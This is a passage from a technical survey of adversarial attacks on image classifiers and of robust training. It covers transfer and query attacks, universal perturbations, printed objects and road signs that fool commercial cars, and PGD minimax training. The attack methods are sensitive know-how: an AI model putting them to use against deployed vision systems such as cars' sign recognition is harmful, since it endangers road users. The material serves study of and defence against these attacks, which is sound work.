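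The next table shows the results of attacking each network with images made without using that network. "Best single source" means whichever of the other four networks produced the most successful attack when used alone.

| Network attacked | Any wrong label, best single source | Any wrong label, four sources | Target label, best single source | Target label, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
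| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The ResNets gave the attacker's target label more often than the other two networks did, perhaps because two of the four source networks used against each ResNet were also ResNets.

Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial service, without knowing its training data, model or list of labels and without querying it to prepare the attack. Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers judged the results by eye. Of the targeted images made to fool four networks, 76% got labels unrelated to the picture, and 18% got labels close to the target. For images made to fool VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai labelled a picture of a dog sled, altered so that the four networks would classify it as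 a rosehip, "cherry", "branch" and "fruit".

These perturbations were much larger than later work generally allows. Their root-mean-square size was about 17 brightness levels for the untargeted ensemble attack and 30 for the targeted one, whereas the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows at most 4. Perturbations below 2 levels fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly to other networks.

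Liu and colleagues found that the input gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, and they concluded that the linear account of transfer does not hold on ImageNet. That conclusion may be too strong, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 would look close to zero but be about nineteen times what chance produces. Liu and colleagues also mapped the labels that the five networks gave to altered versions of one photograph of an anemone fish, and the regions where each network was correct nearly coincided. When the image was moved along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label from all three ResNets was "orange".

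Later attacks transferred even to networks with defences. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), images made to fool four undefended networks fooled eight defended ones 82% of the time on average.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can see the target's probabilities does not need a substitute. Raising and lowering one pixel value by a small amount h gives an estimate of one entry of the input gradient:

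∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries per pixel value, so a full gradient costs 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for an ImageNet one. An attack with many steps has to economise, for example by estimating only some of the entries at each step. Chen and colleagues published an attack based on estimated gradients in 2017.

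If the target returns only a label, nearly all of these differences are zero, because a small change to the image rarely changes the label. The attacker then has to search along the boundary between classes, as Lowd and Meek did with spam filters in 2005. Query attacks work even when no available network resembles the target, but a service can detect thousands of nearly identical requests.

### One perturbation for most images

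All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) looks for a single perturbation v that changes the label of most images. The algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever adding v to an image x leaves its label unchanged, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that crosses the decision boundary, adds this change to v, and moves v back within the size limit if necessary. It stops once v changes the labels of enough images.

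They computed v from 10,000 images at an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255 and tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the share of predicted labels that changed, which slightly overstates the loss of accuracy because some of those predictions were already wrong.

| Network v was computed for | Labels changed, same network | Labels changed, five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
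| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The altered images were mostly assigned to a few dominant classes, which the researchers suspect occupy large regions of the space of images.

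If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, no single perturbation could do much better than random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000, with pixel values from 0 to 255, which is ten times the norm of their ℓ2 version of v. To measure how the directions are related, they computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each image, which points straight at the boundary, scaled it to length 1 and made it a column of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix show how many independent directions are needed to describe its columns. They fell off quickly, so a small number of directions accounts for much of the boundary near natural images.

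To test this, they picked a random vector from the space spanned by the 100 leading directions. At an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, it changed nearly 38% of the labels on new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space and about 85% for v. In a linear two-class classifier, all the columns would be parallel and one direction would be enough. Deep networks are more complicated, but their boundaries around very different photographs still share some weak directions. There is also more than one such perturbation, since processing the training images in a different order produced clearly different ones, with cosines of at most 0.1 between them.

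Training on images with these perturbations helped only a little. After VGG-F had this extra training, a newly computed perturbation v still changed 76.2% of the labels, and further rounds of training brought no improvement.

### Printed and photographed images

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial ImageNet images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight above them, and cropped the pictures automatically. They did not adapt the perturbations to survive being photographed. The table shows the share of adversarial images mislabelled by Inception v3 before printing that it still mislabelled in the photographs, with ε in brightness levels.

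| ε | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87.5% | 59.6% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 66.7% | 47.9% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 53.3% | 47.6% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 28.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking is the reverse of the one for digital files. Repeated steps find finer patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. The researchers saw the same order when they altered the files directly. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

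Each experiment used only 102 images, and photographing caused some errors even on clean images. At ε = 4, the least-likely-class attack had almost no effect after photographing. The network classified 75.8% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 76.8% of the clean ones. FGSM at ε = 16 clearly still worked, with 36.4% accuracy on photographs of attacked images and 79.8% on photographs of clean ones.

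*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) revisited this test with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255. Printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations. The same attacks succeeded when they computed the loss from the network's predictions on the photographed print, and in many cases they reduced accuracy to zero. The resulting images worked poorly when given to the network directly as digital files. The test was small, with six images on each sheet and 113 photographs.

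### Changing distance and angle

A camera in a moving car records a road sign from many positions, unlike a phone held above a page. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs and photographed them at two distances. They tested YOLO, a detector, which has to find the objects in a scene as well as label them. At half a metre, it detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered with repeated sign steps. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, respectively.

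Lu and colleagues concluded that a moving car would read an altered sign correctly most of the time. But their detector missed most of the clean signs at the greater distance, so the attack had few correct detections to prevent. In one case the attack's effect grew with distance. For signs altered with FGSM to fool a classifier, recognition was 47% at half a metre, against 67% for clean signs, and 7% at 1.5 metres, against 30%. The attacks were also designed for a single view, and Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

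Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that this was possible. The plain targeted attack looks for one image that the network labels t:

minimise L(θ, x + δ, t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Athalye and colleagues instead consider a random transformation τ, which covers everything that happens between the object and the network, such as rotation, lighting and camera noise. They minimise the average loss over these transformations:

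minimise E_τ[L(θ, τ(x + δ), t)] over δ, subject to E_τ[d(τ(x + δ), τ(x))] ≤ ε

E_τ is the average over τ, and d is the distance between two images in a colour space designed to match human vision. The limit applies to the images the camera captures rather than to δ. An untargeted attack would maximise the expected loss for the correct class, E_τ[L(θ, τ(x + δ), y)], instead of the single loss used in the ordinary inner maximisation.

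Suppose an attacker can change two values of an object by δ₁ and δ₂, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and the loss of the correct class rises by 2δ₁ − δ₂ seen from the front and by −δ₁ + 3δ₂ seen from the side. Maximizing the loss from the front gives (0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss by 0.3 from the front but lowers it by 0.4 from the side. Maximizing the average loss over the two views gives (0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by only 0.1 from the front but also by 0.2 from the side.

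The researchers cannot compute the average exactly, so they draw new transformations at every step and average the gradients. For a three-dimensional object, x is the colour pattern on its surface. Each pixel in a view of the object is a weighted sum of the pattern's values plus a constant, so the view is Mx + b. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pattern is Mᵀg, where g is the input gradient for that view.

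In simulation, 1,000 flat images received their randomly chosen target labels under an average of 96.4% of random transformations, and the average for 200 combinations of an object and a target was 83.4%. The researchers then printed two objects in 3D and took 100 photographs of each. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle. The model always labelled unaltered prints correctly.

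The method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution, and a wider distribution generally needs a larger perturbation. For the printed objects, the simulated camera distance ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. The distance between a car and a sign changes far more as the car approaches.

### Altered signs and moving cars

In the same year, Evtimov and colleagues altered stop signs with posters and stickers and found that road-sign classifiers misread them from a range of distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

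Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. Evtimov's group had cropped each sign closely and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign itself and places its box less accurately, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time. This is a good reason not to assume that a pattern that fools a classifier will also fool a car. It does not show that detectors are safe, because the signs were not designed to fool a detector, and Lu and colleagues claim only that there was no evidence yet of a pattern that could.

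*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving, without access to its model. The broadest test so far, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), had less alarming results. The team first reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, with success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% on academic models, then tried attacks of this kind on four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average for transfer in the original papers was 51.6%.

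A probable reason is that the cars remember signs. Once the system detects one, it keeps it in memory until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. To make a false sign appear, succeeding once is enough. If there are n such moments and the attack succeeds at each with an independent probability p, the chances are

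pⁿ for hiding a sign, and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for making one appear

Over ten moments, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides a sign throughout in only 35% of cases, while one that works 10% of the time makes a false sign appear at least once in 65%. Successive video frames are not really independent, so these figures only illustrate the difference. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. They tested the cars only against hiding attacks, and the same memory should make false signs a greater danger.

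### Whether real attackers need small perturbations

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether anyone would attack a stop sign this way. Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction has no reason to keep the change small and can cover or deface the sign. Detectors also miss some ordinary signs, and a sign may be absent, so a self-driving car has to be safe without relying on every sign. The paper also questions whether a classifier is better if it resists imperceptible changes but makes more errors on ordinary signs. The noise that spammers added to their images gives the objection some support, because it was easy to see and was not computed from the filter.

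Carlini and colleagues defend small perturbation limits as a minimum requirement. They clearly are a minimum requirement against an attacker who can submit any file that still looks right to a person. That attacker can use every small perturbation, so accuracy against the attacker cannot exceed robust accuracy within the small limit.

The argument is weaker for road signs. A person with stickers can make large changes to part of a sign but cannot adjust every pixel of the camera's image by 8/255. A network could therefore resist every perturbation within that limit and still misread a sign with a sticker on it, or fail within the limit in ways that no sticker can exploit. Testing with small perturbations is a minimum for systems that accept files from strangers, but it gives at best indirect evidence about a car, and tests on the whole vehicle are more informative.

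## 2015 to 2018: robust training as a minimax problem

The adversarial training of 2014 used examples from a single attack, and there was no guarantee that the resulting networks would resist others. In 2015 researchers began to formulate robust training as an optimisation problem, in which the defender chooses weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause. In 2017 Mądry's group used repeated gradient steps to tackle this problem, and later attacks only slightly reduced the measured robustness of the networks they trained.

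### From worst-case decisions to a training objective

Mądry and colleagues trace the formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1939 and 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the greatest possible risk. Suppose one decision leads to a loss of 0 or 10, depending on circumstances, and another to a loss of 4 or 5. Wald's rule picks the second, however unlikely the loss of 10 is. Robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, applies the same rule to problems with unreliable data. The data can vary within a stated uncertainty set, and the goal is to find the solution with the best worst-case result over that set.

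Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, applied this to neural networks, with the allowed perturbations of each training image as its uncertainty set. They point out that in simpler models the worst case often reduces to a familiar penalty. In least squares, one looks for coefficients w that make ‖Aw − b‖₂ small, where A is a table of measurements. If an adversary may add any table of errors to A, provided the squares of its entries sum to at most γ², the worst case is exactly

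‖Aw − b‖₂ + γ‖w‖₂

so guarding against bad measurements and penalising large coefficients are the same thing. The term ε‖w‖₁ in the worst-case loss of logistic regression has the same origin. A deep network has no such formula, and the defender has to search for the worst case.

In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, the full problem is

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

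where E is the average over images x and their labels y. In practice it is an average over the training set. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside it is training. Mądry and colleagues call the whole a saddle point problem. The conference version of their paper credits three papers of 2015 with the first explicit statement of it for adversarial examples: the one by Shaham's group, one by Lyu and colleagues, and Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*.

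Goodfellow's group had averaged the loss on the clean image with the loss on its FGSM version. Huang's and Shaham's groups trained only on perturbed images, as the formula requires. Both still solved the inner maximisation with a single step on a linear approximation of the loss. With an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 on MNIST, a convolutional network trained by Huang and colleagues kept 96.3% accuracy under a one-step attack, compared with 90.7% for Goodfellow's mixture and 51.9% for ordinary training. Shaham and colleagues generated 1,203 adversarial digits that an ordinary network misclassified, and their retrained network labelled 80.0% of them correctly. Its accuracy on clean digits also rose, from 99.09% to 99.33%.

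One-step tests were too weak to support such figures. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Huang and colleagues, a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, kept 74.7% accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 without adversarial training. A year later, Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled another ordinary CIFAR-10 network with perturbations averaging about a third of that size, so the one-step attack had probably missed most of the adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues pointed to a clearer sign of weak testing in the results of Shaham's group, who reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That limit is large enough to turn every image a uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

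### One inner maximisation by hand

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, is the basic iterative method started from a random point in the allowed set instead of the original image. A small example shows why the start can matter. Suppose an image has two pixel values, the units are such that each may change by at most 1, and a perturbation raises the loss by

δ₁ + δ₂ − 1.5δ₁δ₂

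The gradient is (1 − 1.5δ₂, 1 − 1.5δ₁). At the original image it is (1, 1), so FGSM moves in one step to the corner (1, 1), where the loss is 0.5 higher. The table shows PGD with steps of 0.25 from two starting points.

| Step | From the original image | Rise in loss | From a random start | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.13 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.41 | (0.45, 0.15) | 0.50 |
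| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.63 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.68 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.66 | (0.95, 0.15) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.63 | (1, −0.1) | 1.05 |
| 5 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.66 | (1, −0.35) | 1.18 |
| 6 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.63 | (1, −0.6) | 1.30 |
| 7 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.66 | (1, −0.85) | 1.43 |
| 8 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.63 | (1, −1) | 1.50 |

When the search starts from the original image, both entries of the gradient stay equal, so it never leaves the diagonal. It ends up jumping back and forth across (2/3, 2/3), where the gradient is zero. The loss at that point is the highest on the diagonal, but it rises from there in the direction of (1, −1). The random start puts the search off the diagonal. At step 2 the first value has passed 2/3 and the second has not, so the gradient for the second value turns negative and the search moves to the corner (1, −1), where the loss has risen by 1.5, the largest increase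 any allowed perturbation can produce.

The search can still get stuck from a random start if both values pass 2/3 in the same step. With steps of 0.25, this happens for about 12% of starting points. Three independent starts would all get stuck only about 0.2% of the time, so testers usually run PGD several times and keep the best result.

### The training loop

Adversarial training with PGD repeats the following for every batch of training images:

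1. Draw a random perturbation within the limit for each image.
2. With the weights fixed, compute the input gradient at the perturbed image, take a step of size α along its sign, and clip the result to the allowed set. Do this k times.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and its gradient with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as constants.
4. Update the weights, discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

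Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST, and ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10. Neither search can cross the whole allowed range for a pixel value. On MNIST, for example, the steps cover at most 0.4, and the range is 0.6 wide. They gave each image only one random start per pass through the data, because the image gets a new one on the next pass.

Each attack step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. According to Mądry and colleagues, training with k attack steps therefore takes k + 1 times as long as usual. With their settings, it takes eight times as long for CIFAR-10 and 41 times as long for MNIST.

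### Why training at the maximiser is allowed

Step 3 needs a justification. The best perturbation depends on the weights, so a change in the weights also changes the attack, and the loop ignores this. To see what is at stake, replace the factor 1.5 in the example with a number c that the defender can adjust:

δ₁ + δ₂ − cδ₁δ₂

This expression is linear in each value separately, so its maximum is at a corner. For positive c, the candidates are 2 − c at (1, 1) and c at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The worst-case rise in the loss is the larger of these two, which the defender minimizes by choosing c = 1.

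With the perturbation held fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to c is −δ₁δ₂. At c = 1.5, the maximiser (1, −1) gives a derivative of +1, so gradient descent correctly lowers c towards 1. The FGSM point (1, 1) gives −1, so training on it raises c. At c = 3, the FGSM step lowers the loss by 1, while the worst perturbation raises it by 3. The stalled search at (0.75, 0.75) also gives a negative derivative. The defender can safely ignore how the attacker would respond to a change in c only when the perturbation is the true maximiser.

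Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, makes this general. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss over the allowed perturbations. If the allowed set is closed and bounded, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights exists and varies continuously, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A slight change in the weights may shift the best perturbation a little, but near a maximum this shift hardly changes the loss, so it contributes nothing to the gradient.

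Deep networks meet only one of the theorem's conditions, the one on the allowed set. Common units such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD may find only a local maximum. They argue that the theorem still holds for an attacker confined to the neighbourhood of that maximum, so each update at least lowers the loss there. The update may still raise the loss elsewhere, as the FGSM defender did in the example.

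The maximiser may also not be unique. Mądry and colleagues wrongly state as a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. At c = 1 the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) tie, with derivatives of −1 and +1, and the worst-case loss rises whichever way c moves. Their proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, which does not imply that it falls in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues more carefully claim the result only for almost all weights. Ties are rare among weights chosen at random, but minimising a maximum often leads to one, as it does here. With small steps and an average over thousands of images, the likely effect is some jitter near the solution.

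The evidence that the loop works is therefore mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial versions of the training images fell steadily. By the end, their MNIST network and their larger CIFAR-10 network labelled every training image correctly under the attack used in training.

### A hundred thousand starts

To check whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, they ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

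The maxima were far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the allowed set, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. Between two maxima, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. So an image has very many adversarial examples around it, and most of them are about equally bad.

From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD is robust to all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, which protects only against adversaries with limited computing power. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist.

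The restart study is weaker evidence for the conjecture than its size suggests. All 100,000 runs follow the gradient of the same loss, so they all fail if that gradient is uninformative. Small differences in loss can also change the predicted label. On the MNIST network, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%, so for some images only a few of the starts led to a wrong label.

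The paper also refers to guaranteed robustness, but the guarantee applies to the exact minimax problem, not to a trained network. If the true maximum loss for an image is below 0.69, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss under PGD does not prove that the network is robust.

### Capacity and results

A robust network needs more capacity than one that is only accurate on unperturbed images, because it has to give the same label to a whole box around each image, not just to the image itself. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a network that had two and four filters in its two convolutional layers, then repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every digit the same label.

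For CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with one with layers ten times as wide. The table gives the accuracy on the 10,000 test images at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
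| Wide | ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Training on PGD examples raised the wider network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%. The extra width improved clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, but accuracy under the strongest attack by only 2.1 points. Under AutoAttack, which later became the standard test, the wider network's accuracy was about 44%.

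The wide network classified all of its attacked training images correctly but fewer than half of the attacked test images, so its remaining weakness was generalisation. Mądry and colleagues present the perfect training score as evidence that the optimisation is tractable. The score also means that a better optimiser alone would not have helped much. Later work on robust overfitting, larger networks and more data addressed the gap between training and test accuracy on attacked images.

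Attacks transferred from other networks did less damage. Accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples made for a second network trained in the same way, and 86.0% on those made for a network trained normally, just below the clean accuracy of 87.3%. If the defence is real, one would expect the white-box attack to be the strongest, as it was here.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3 the network was 98.8% accurate on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 starts. Mądry and colleagues published both networks and invited others to attack them. They received about fifteen entries for MNIST, and the best black-box attack among them left accuracy at roughly 93%.

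They also examined the first layer of the MNIST network, which used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter followed by a ReLU computes max(αx − β, 0), which is zero for every pixel below a threshold. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so an attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, and a threshold between those values removes much of the attack. The network learned these filters during adversarial training. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

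Photographs have few pure blacks and whites, so this trick does not carry over to them, which helps explain why MNIST looked much easier than CIFAR-10. The trick also depends on the perturbation limit, and the network's accuracy fell sharply just beyond ε = 0.3. The gradient is exactly zero for pixels below the threshold, which can mislead an attacker who uses a different norm. Mądry and colleagues report good accuracy even at an ℓ2 limit of 4.5, but testing with PGD can make an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations look far more robust to ℓ2 perturbations than it is.

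### Label leaking and ensemble adversarial training

In the rows for FGSM training, the wide network labelled 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly but only 90.3% of clean images, so the attack made the images easier to classify. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had described this effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) and called it label leaking. FGSM computes its pattern from the correct label in one simple step, so the pattern carries information about the label, and a network trained on such patterns can learn to recognise them. Kurakin's group recommended computing the perturbation without the true label, for instance from the label the network predicts.

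The transfer experiments of Mądry and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to resist little beyond the attack used in its training. Its accuracy was only 53.7% on FGSM examples made for an ordinary network with the same architecture. A black-box attack should not beat the white-box version of the same attack, and when it does, the network's own gradient is probably misleading. Adding a small random perturbation before the FGSM step did not expose the problem, since accuracy stayed at 95.0%, but seven steps of PGD reduced accuracy to zero.

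Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues addressed this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). A network that trains on its own one-step examples can lower its loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface so that the single step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. Raising c in the two-value example bends the surface in this way. The group therefore also trained on adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks. The network in training cannot influence those examples, so it can lower its loss on them only by becoming robust to them.

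The method made networks more resistant to transferred attacks and was practical on ImageNet, where running PGD in every training step took a great deal of computation at the time. It did not protect against white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues note that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way, and later transfer attacks also fooled them.

### Cheaper training and catastrophic overfitting

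PGD training took so much computation that researchers returned to shorter attacks. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that one backward pass can compute the gradients with respect to both the weights and the pixels. Their method uses each batch several times in a row, updating the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass each time, and makes fewer passes through the data to compensate. The perturbation is always one weight update out of date, but the researchers report training 7 to 30 times faster than comparable methods.

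In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter trained on FGSM examples, starting each attack from a random point in the allowed set. Combined with other methods for speeding up ordinary training, this produced a CIFAR-10 network with 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 in six minutes. The free method had taken ten hours to reach the same accuracy. One step can be enough when the perturbation limit is small, because the loss is often nearly linear within that limit. Mądry and colleagues had already noted that FGSM and PGD find similar examples in that case.

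One-step training can also collapse, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD rises for several epochs (passes through the training data), then drops to almost zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a case where randomly started FGSM training at 16/255 collapsed in the ninth epoch.

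Lin traces the start of the collapse to what he calls abnormal adversarial examples, training images that the inner step perturbs to mislead the network but that fail to mislead it. Before the collapse, they distort the boundary between classes only slightly. Training on them increases the distortion, which produces more of them. The two-value example behaves the same way. Once c exceeds 2, the FGSM step lowers the loss, and training on the result increases c further.

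Lin reports that suppressing these examples during training can prevent the collapse. He also found that the collapsing network comes to depend on shortcuts in some of its layers, which defeat the one-step attack without making the network robust. Perturbing the weights during training disrupts these shortcuts. He treats the collapse as a form of memorisation, related to ordinary overfitting. Training with these remedies still requires little computation, but anyone who uses them still has to test the network with a multi-step attack, because accuracy against the one-step attack does not reveal the collapse.

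### Two players with different objectives

In the minimax problem, the attacker maximizes the cross-entropy loss and the defender minimizes it. But both care about the predicted label, and the perturbation with the highest loss does not always change it. Robey, Latorre and colleagues object to the minimax formulation on these grounds in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023).

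They argue that substituting the loss for the classification error suits only the defender. The error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the loss divided by 0.69 is never below it. Making this upper bound small therefore makes the error small too. If the true worst-case loss averages 0.2, an attacker can succeed on at most 29% of images. But an attacker who makes the bound large isn't guaranteed to cause any errors, because the error may still be 0.

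They therefore give the attacker a separate objective:

maximise over δ: the largest value of z_k − z_y among the wrong classes k

An attack succeeds when this margin is positive, so its maximum determines whether an image has an adversarial example. The attacker runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The defender then minimises the cross-entropy at that perturbation. The paper's title refers to the fact that the two objectives no longer add up to zero.

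Huang and colleagues came close to this in 2015, when they proposed an attack that aimed directly at misclassification by moving towards the class whose boundary appeared nearest. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinary two-layer MNIST network to 7.4%, compared with 20.1% for a step chosen to increase the loss. But with ten classes it needed ten times as much computation, so for lack of time they trained with the loss-based attack.

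Changing the objective seems to bring only a modest gain once the attack takes many steps. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on Carlini and Wagner's margin instead of the cross-entropy, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.8%, against 45.8% with the cross-entropy. Robey's group report robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training, but without the deterioration late in training. Danskin's theorem no longer applies to the new formulation, because it concerns the gradient of a maximum and the defender's loss now differs from the quantity the attacker maximises.

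### Who moves first

In this formula, the defender sets the weights first, and the attacker then chooses a perturbation for them. Reversing the order can only help the defender, who would then know the perturbation in advance. The two orders give the same result when the problem has a true saddle point, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own. Despite the name "saddle point problem", a deep network isn't guaranteed to have one.

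Suppose a defender can choose between classifiers A and B, and an attacker between two perturbations of an image:

| | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | wrong | right |
| Classifier B | right | wrong |

The attacker always wins if the defender commits to either classifier first, while the defender always wins if the attacker has to commit first. If the defender instead chooses between the classifiers by tossing a coin for each image, and the attacker can't see the result, each perturbation succeeds half the time. The defender's error then falls from 100% to 50%. A random mixture of two networks with equally poor robust accuracy can therefore do better than either network alone.

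Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters* (2020) that, under mild conditions on the data, for any deterministic classifier there is a randomised one that does better against an optimal attacker. They also reported experiments in which a mixture of networks considerably outperformed adversarial training.

The experiments held up less well than the theorem. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the PGD attack used to test such mixtures was unsuitable for them, and that a better attack removed much of their apparent advantage. The mixture helps only when no single perturbation fools both A and B, but adversarial examples often transfer between networks. An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly can also keep trying until the coin picks a network that the image fools. A single network that classified both perturbed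 images correctly would beat the mixture, so part of the benefit comes from the limits of the available networks.

### Whether the worst case is the right goal

Wald's rule attends only to the worst outcome and ignores how likely it is. If one allowed perturbation in a billion fools a network, the image counts as a failure, exactly as it would if half of them did. An alternative is probabilistic robustness, which Webb and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is the probability that the network gives the right label when δ comes from a stated random distribution:

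PR = P(z_k(x + δ) < z_y(x + δ) for every wrong class k)

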